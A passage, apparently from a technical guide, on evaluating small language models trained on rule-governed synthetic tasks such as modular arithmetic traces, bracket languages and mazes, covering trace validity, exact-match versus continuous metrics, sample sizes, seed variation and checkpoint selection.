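A checker can examine every token in games and routes, but some evaluations check only the final answer and can miss rules broken earlier in the output. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in program-generated arithmetic problems.

Each problem defines a set of quantities, some as fixed numbers and others in terms of one another, and asks for one of them. The model calculates the necessary quantities step by step in a trace, then gives the answer. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16. The checker tests whether each step uses the right quantities. If two quantities both equal 21 and a step uses the wrong one, the answer is still correct but the trace is invalid.

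The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on longer ones, with 4,096 problems at each length:

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column is a share of the correct answers. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces, none because of an arithmetic error. Just under half failed checks that need only the trace, mostly because the checker couldn't parse them. The other 384 passed those checks, so a checker that looked only at format and arithmetic would have accepted them. They failed only when compared with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

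Some wrong steps lead to correct answers by luck, because there are only 23 possible answers and zero is common, since anything multiplied by zero is zero. A program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. The final answer is therefore a weaker test of rule-following than it would be with a larger range of answers.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces from unrelated problems. None of its traces were valid, but it answered 82% of problems of familiar lengths correctly. A model trained to give answers without a trace answered 88% correctly. Many of the shorter problems therefore don't require written working. On problems with 15 operations, the model with valid traces answered 98.8% correctly, and the model without traces answered 25% correctly.

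Another test kept the text of each problem but changed which quantity the question asked for. In training, the question had always asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations. After the change, the model still answered most problems correctly, but it more often calculated quantities it didn't need. Between 89% and 97% of these were on the path to the quantity in the original question. Ordinary test problems can't show whether a model works out what the question needs or works towards the end of the chain, because both produce the same trace.

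These results show that an evaluator who cares about the rules has to check the steps as well as the answer, especially on problems longer than those in training. They don't show how the model arrives at its answers internally, and Puduppully and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### Building a test from unusual inputs

An evaluator should first check that every unusual input is legal and has a valid completion. If a detour leaves no way to the destination, the model is bound to fail, whatever it has learned. The completion should also be short enough for the model to handle, unless the evaluator wants to test length.

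Length and nesting need separate tests. The strings `( ( ( ( ) ) ) )` and `( ) ( ) ( ) ( )` have the same length, but the first has four levels of nesting and the second has one. If the training data contain at most three levels, the evaluator can test deeper strings of familiar lengths, then longer strings with at most three levels. Changing both from the start would make a failure hard to interpret. Training with end tokens can also harm performance on longer outputs, so the evaluator needs to count content errors and stopping errors separately.

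For detours, the evaluator replaces some of the model's tokens with other legal ones and lets the model continue. For example, when a bracket model is about to close a bracket, the evaluator might make it open another first. In the a-and-b language, detours are possible only before the first b. The evaluator should begin with one detour per output, because with many detours it is hard to tell which one caused a failure.

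Testing compression requires different prefixes that lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues found them by choosing a state and taking two random walks backwards from it. For example, the bracket prefixes `( ) [` and `[ ] [` both leave one square bracket open, so the same continuations are legal after each.

Distinction tests need continuations long enough to reach the point where two states differ. After `( ( [` and `[ ( [`, the next two closing brackets must be the same, and only the third differs. A test that stops after one or two tokens would not detect that a model had failed to track the outermost bracket. Length also matters in compression tests. The random-walk taxi model scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared single next tokens and 50% when they compared full continuations.

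A search for errors takes more computation because the program has to run the model on every legal option before choosing one. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, it took 10 to 20 times as long as attacks that needed one prediction per move. For the ordinary model trained on ten million random games, the search took about 29 seconds per game on one graphics processor. The evaluator should run the search from both familiar and unfamiliar starting points, and keep each sequence that causes a failure to test later checkpoints on it. If the search finds nothing, the model may still have errors that a different search would find.

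## Choosing metrics, sample sizes and checkpoints

Detours and error searches find faults that don't show up in a loss curve, but an evaluator rarely has time to run every test on every checkpoint. It helps to decide before training which metric to rank the models by, how many outputs to measure it on and how to pick the checkpoint.

### What each metric needs and misses

| Metric | Needs | Detects | Misses |
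|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Held-out data | Overall fit to the data | Whether the remaining loss comes from broken rules |
| Excess loss | The generator's true probabilities | Distance from a perfect model | Whether the fault is invalid output or a wrong mix of valid output |
| Loss at constrained positions | A program that marks those positions | Slow learning of a rule | Errors after the model's own mistakes |
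| Invalid mass | The legal tokens at each position | Probability on forbidden tokens, even when the top token is legal | Errors after the model's own mistakes |
| Rule error | The legal tokens at each position | Forbidden tokens that rank first | Forbidden tokens that rank lower |
| Validity rate | Generated outputs, a checker, fixed decoding settings | Any broken rule in a complete output | Valid outputs the model never writes |
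| Stopping errors | Generated outputs, a high length limit, the legal stopping points | Early, late and missing endings | Errors in content |
| Coverage | A complete list of valid outputs or a large reference sample | Missing or overproduced valid outputs | How often the model breaks the rules |
| Tests on unusual inputs | Legal inputs that are rare in training | Methods that work only on familiar inputs | Faults that other inputs would expose |

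An evaluator can compute the first five from the model's probabilities after correct prefixes, which takes little enough compute to do at every checkpoint. The validity rate matters most if another program will use each output unchecked, but coverage may matter more if a checker will discard the invalid ones.

### Exact answers in a maze benchmark

In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, Potapov (2026) trained small transformers on mazes of 9 to 20 cells. In one task, the model reads a text map and a list of moves, then writes the player's final position. The main score is exact-match accuracy under greedy decoding, so one wrong byte makes the answer wrong. Potapov keeps the loss on the answer's bytes as a diagnostic, but the results tables give only accuracy.

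Exact match suits this task because each question has one correct answer. An exact-match score also depends on whether it counts single items or whole sequences. In another task, the model describes the result of each move, such as a wall blocking the way. A standard transformer got 98.1% of the descriptions right, but only 86.9% of the eight-description sequences entirely right. If errors were independent, 98.1% accuracy per description would give 85.7% for whole sequences, so the two scores reflect nearly the same performance. Neither score measures free-running generation, because the model was always given the true earlier descriptions.

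When a question has several correct answers, exact match can reject valid outputs. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) describes a maze where the model's path and the stored answer both take 70 moves, but exact match counts the model's path as wrong.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a more serious case. An earlier training program had added rotated and reflected copies of each maze and its stored path. The transformed paths were still as short as possible, but they no longer followed the rule that the test answers used to choose among equally short paths. Exact-match accuracy was 84.6% without the copies and 11.7% with them. Measuring how much worse the model had become at solving mazes would require a checker that accepts any shortest path.

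### Continuous and all-or-nothing scores

Validity and exact match are all-or-nothing scores, so steady improvement can look sudden, as in the earlier example of an answer with 15 sums. Researchers dispute whether this explains sudden gains in much larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which performance stays close to chance until models reach a certain size, then rises sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how the answers are scored.

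The table compares exact match with the average number of wrong digits for a five-digit answer with independent errors:

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls at a constant rate, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then climbs. A small test exaggerates this effect. With only 100 questions, the model in the first row would score zero 78% of the time.

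Schaeffer and colleagues found both effects in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one would have to change, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

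A continuous score is useful for tracking progress, but it can measure something other than what the user cares about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance was not closely related to exact match on a word-unscrambling task. In a bracket language, `( ( ) ) )` is one edit away from a valid string, but a program that needs balanced brackets will reject it.

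Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that some thresholds remain even when performance is measured with continuous scores. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam sets, the probability of the correct answer, a continuous score, showed the same threshold.

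Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average if that option is right a quarter of the time. The score can therefore halve while the model's probabilities remain unrelated to which option is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that jumps disappear in another family of models, so this objection weakens that part of their evidence.

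Rule error also depends on how the model divides probability among the forbidden tokens. This follows from a point about multiple-choice tests in Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues' *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which is that accuracy depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers as well as on the probability of the right one. Suppose the only legal token has a probability of 0.3. The model makes a rule error if one forbidden token has the remaining 0.7, but not if ten forbidden tokens have 0.07 each. The loss is 1.20 nats and the invalid mass is 0.7 in both cases.

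Some jumps in accuracy reflect real differences between individual models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 models of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but someone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump.

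To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues instead used the highest loss on any token in the correct answer, and still found the two groups. This score is continuous but, like validity, depends on the weakest point in the output. If it is below 0.69 nats, every correct token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding produces the whole correct answer.

For a rule-governed task, the evaluator can rank models by validity and track progress with invalid mass or loss at constrained positions. Average loss is a poor substitute because it can fall for thousands of steps before the model learns the rule.

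### How many outputs to test

A validity rate from a finite sample is an estimate. For n independent outputs with an observed validity rate v, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Moku and Ju's validity rate of 95.3% on 1,000 molecules has a standard error of 0.67 percentage points, so the interval is 95.3% plus or minus 1.3 points.

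This formula doesn't work when a model makes no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. Potapov's best model, which updates a grid-shaped memory after each move, answered all 1,000 validation questions correctly in two of the tasks. But a model with a true error rate of 0.3% would have a 5% chance of making no errors in 1,000 questions. After n questions without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 error-free questions.

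Comparing two good models takes larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, the number of independent outputs needed from each model is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[v_A(1-v_A)+v_B(1-v_B)]}{(v_A-v_B)^2}$$

Detecting the difference between validity rates of 98.0% and 98.6% takes about 7,300 outputs per model. With 1,000 outputs per model, the chance of detecting it is 18%. Moku and Ju's models with eight and sixteen passes had validity rates of 98.6% and 98.7%. Detecting that difference would take about 209,000 outputs per model.

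Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose one model fails on 2.0% of prompts, the other fails on 1.4%, and both fail on 1.2%. The comparison then depends on the 1.0% of prompts where only one model fails, and about 2,200 prompts are enough to detect the difference. This doesn't help when models generate from the start marker alone, because their outputs have no prompts in common.

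Ten outputs for each of 100 prompts usually give less information than one output for each of 1,000 prompts, because some prompts are harder than others. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The same problem affects rule error when one string contributes many constrained positions.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates the randomness in a model's answers from the randomness in which questions are in the test. Averaging repeated answers to the same questions reduces only the first. A curve that uses the same prompts at every checkpoint can therefore look smooth even if those prompts are unusually easy. For many rule-governed tasks, a program can generate new prompts, and adding them to the test reduces both kinds of error.

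When the metric allows it, reading probabilities directly is more precise than sampling. If a model gives forbidden tokens a total probability of 1% at some position, the evaluator can read that figure exactly, while 1,000 samples would estimate it to within about 0.6 percentage points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

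### Variation between training runs

A larger sample gives a better estimate for one trained model. It doesn't show what would happen if someone trained the same design again with a different seed. If R runs each produce n outputs, the standard error of the average validity rate is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\frac{v(1-v)}{n}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the true validity rate between runs. Suppose five runs have validity rates of 98.9%, 98.7%, 98.2%, 97.9% and 96.8%, each measured on 10,000 outputs. Sampling error for each run is only about 0.14 points, but the rates have a standard deviation of 0.83 points. The average is 98.1% with a standard error of 0.37 points. Testing ten times as many outputs would leave the standard error at 0.37, while training 20 runs instead of five would roughly halve it.

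Training more runs takes a lot of compute, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to estimate the variation between runs with less. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between runs also tended to vary more across the last checkpoints of a single run. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the highest and lowest accuracy in the last 30 checkpoints differed by 1.7 points.

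This shortcut could miss the two groups that Zhao and colleagues found, because a run in the low group may have steady scores. Training loss can miss such groups too. In another experiment, they reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter model and retrained it with 80 seeds. The training losses formed a single smooth peak, while losses on multiple-choice questions fell into separate clusters. Averaging over seeds can hide such groups, so evaluators should report the result of every run.

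### Choosing a checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score and then reporting that score overstates its accuracy. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* tested two 6.82-million-parameter designs on the same 1,000 mazes every 3,255 steps, or 20 times per run. Their best checkpoints scored 94.2% and 94.5%. If all 20 checkpoints in a run had a true accuracy of 94% and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 95.4%. The real bias is probably smaller because the checkpoints share test mazes, but a difference of 0.3 points is too small to rank the designs. The paper describes their best accuracy as about the same and notes that one was less stable later in training.

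A better procedure is to fix the behavioural metric, decoding settings, number of outputs and checkpoint interval before training. The evaluator then selects the checkpoint that scores best on one set of prompts, tests it once on a new set and reports the second result. If the model generates without prompts, a new random sample can serve as the second set. The evaluator repeats this for every seed, because reporting only the best seed would reintroduce the bias.

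If several checkpoints have rule-following and validity scores too close to separate, it is reasonable to choose the one with the lowest validation loss, since it probably matches the mix of valid outputs better. Otherwise, loss should be used only as a diagnostic. Validation loss can rise while behaviour improves, so stopping training at its minimum may miss the best checkpoint.

Averaging scores across neighbouring checkpoints can also make it easier to detect a difference between two runs. In an example from Wang, two models' scores on programming tasks differed by 1.7 standard errors at one checkpoint and by 3.5 after averaging over five. The average describes a stage of training, so an evaluator still has to test the checkpoint that someone will use.

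### A report on two invented models

Suppose a program writes twelve opening brackets, choosing each at random from four kinds, then closes them in reverse order and ends the string. Only the opening brackets are random, so the loss floor is 12 × ln 4, or 16.64 nats per string. Models A and B below are hypothetical. The evaluator has already selected a checkpoint of each and measures its validity rate on 10,000 new samples at temperature 1.

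| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, nats per string | 16.69 | 16.87 |
| Excess loss | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Loss on the opening brackets | 16.64 | 16.86 |
| Loss on the closing brackets and end token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Invalid mass where the string should end | 5% | 1% |
| Rule error | 0% | 0% |
| Validity rate | 95.0% ± 0.4 | 99.0% ± 0.2 |
| Strings with an extra closing bracket | 5.0% | 1.0% |
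| Round brackets among the opening brackets | 25% | 34% |
| Valid endings after a long run of one kind | 81% | 98% |

Model A has the lower loss, but its outputs are invalid five times as often because all of its excess loss comes from the second half of the string, as the two rows that split the loss show. Almost all of Model B's excess comes from the opening brackets, where it chooses round ones too often. Every kind is legal there, so this error doesn't make its outputs invalid.

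Model A's invalid strings are all stopping errors. They have one closing bracket too many because the model gives the end token a probability of 0.95 where it should give 1. Rule error doesn't measure this because the end token still ranks first. Across five seeds, validity ranges from 94.2% to 95.9% for model A and from 98.7% to 99.2% for model B, so model B's higher validity doesn't depend on a single run.

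For the last row, the evaluator supplied 1,000 sequences of opening brackets, each with at least eight consecutive brackets of the same kind. Only one in 4,096 of the program's strings contains such a run, so these cases barely affect the ordinary validity rate. Model A fails on almost a fifth of them, perhaps because it uses changes in bracket kind to track its position.

Model B is the better choice if every sampled string will be used without checking. If a checker can discard invalid strings, model A is better for ordinary generation, because its remaining outputs match the data while model B's still contain too many round brackets. If users will supply the opening brackets themselves, model A first needs more training on long runs of one kind of bracket.
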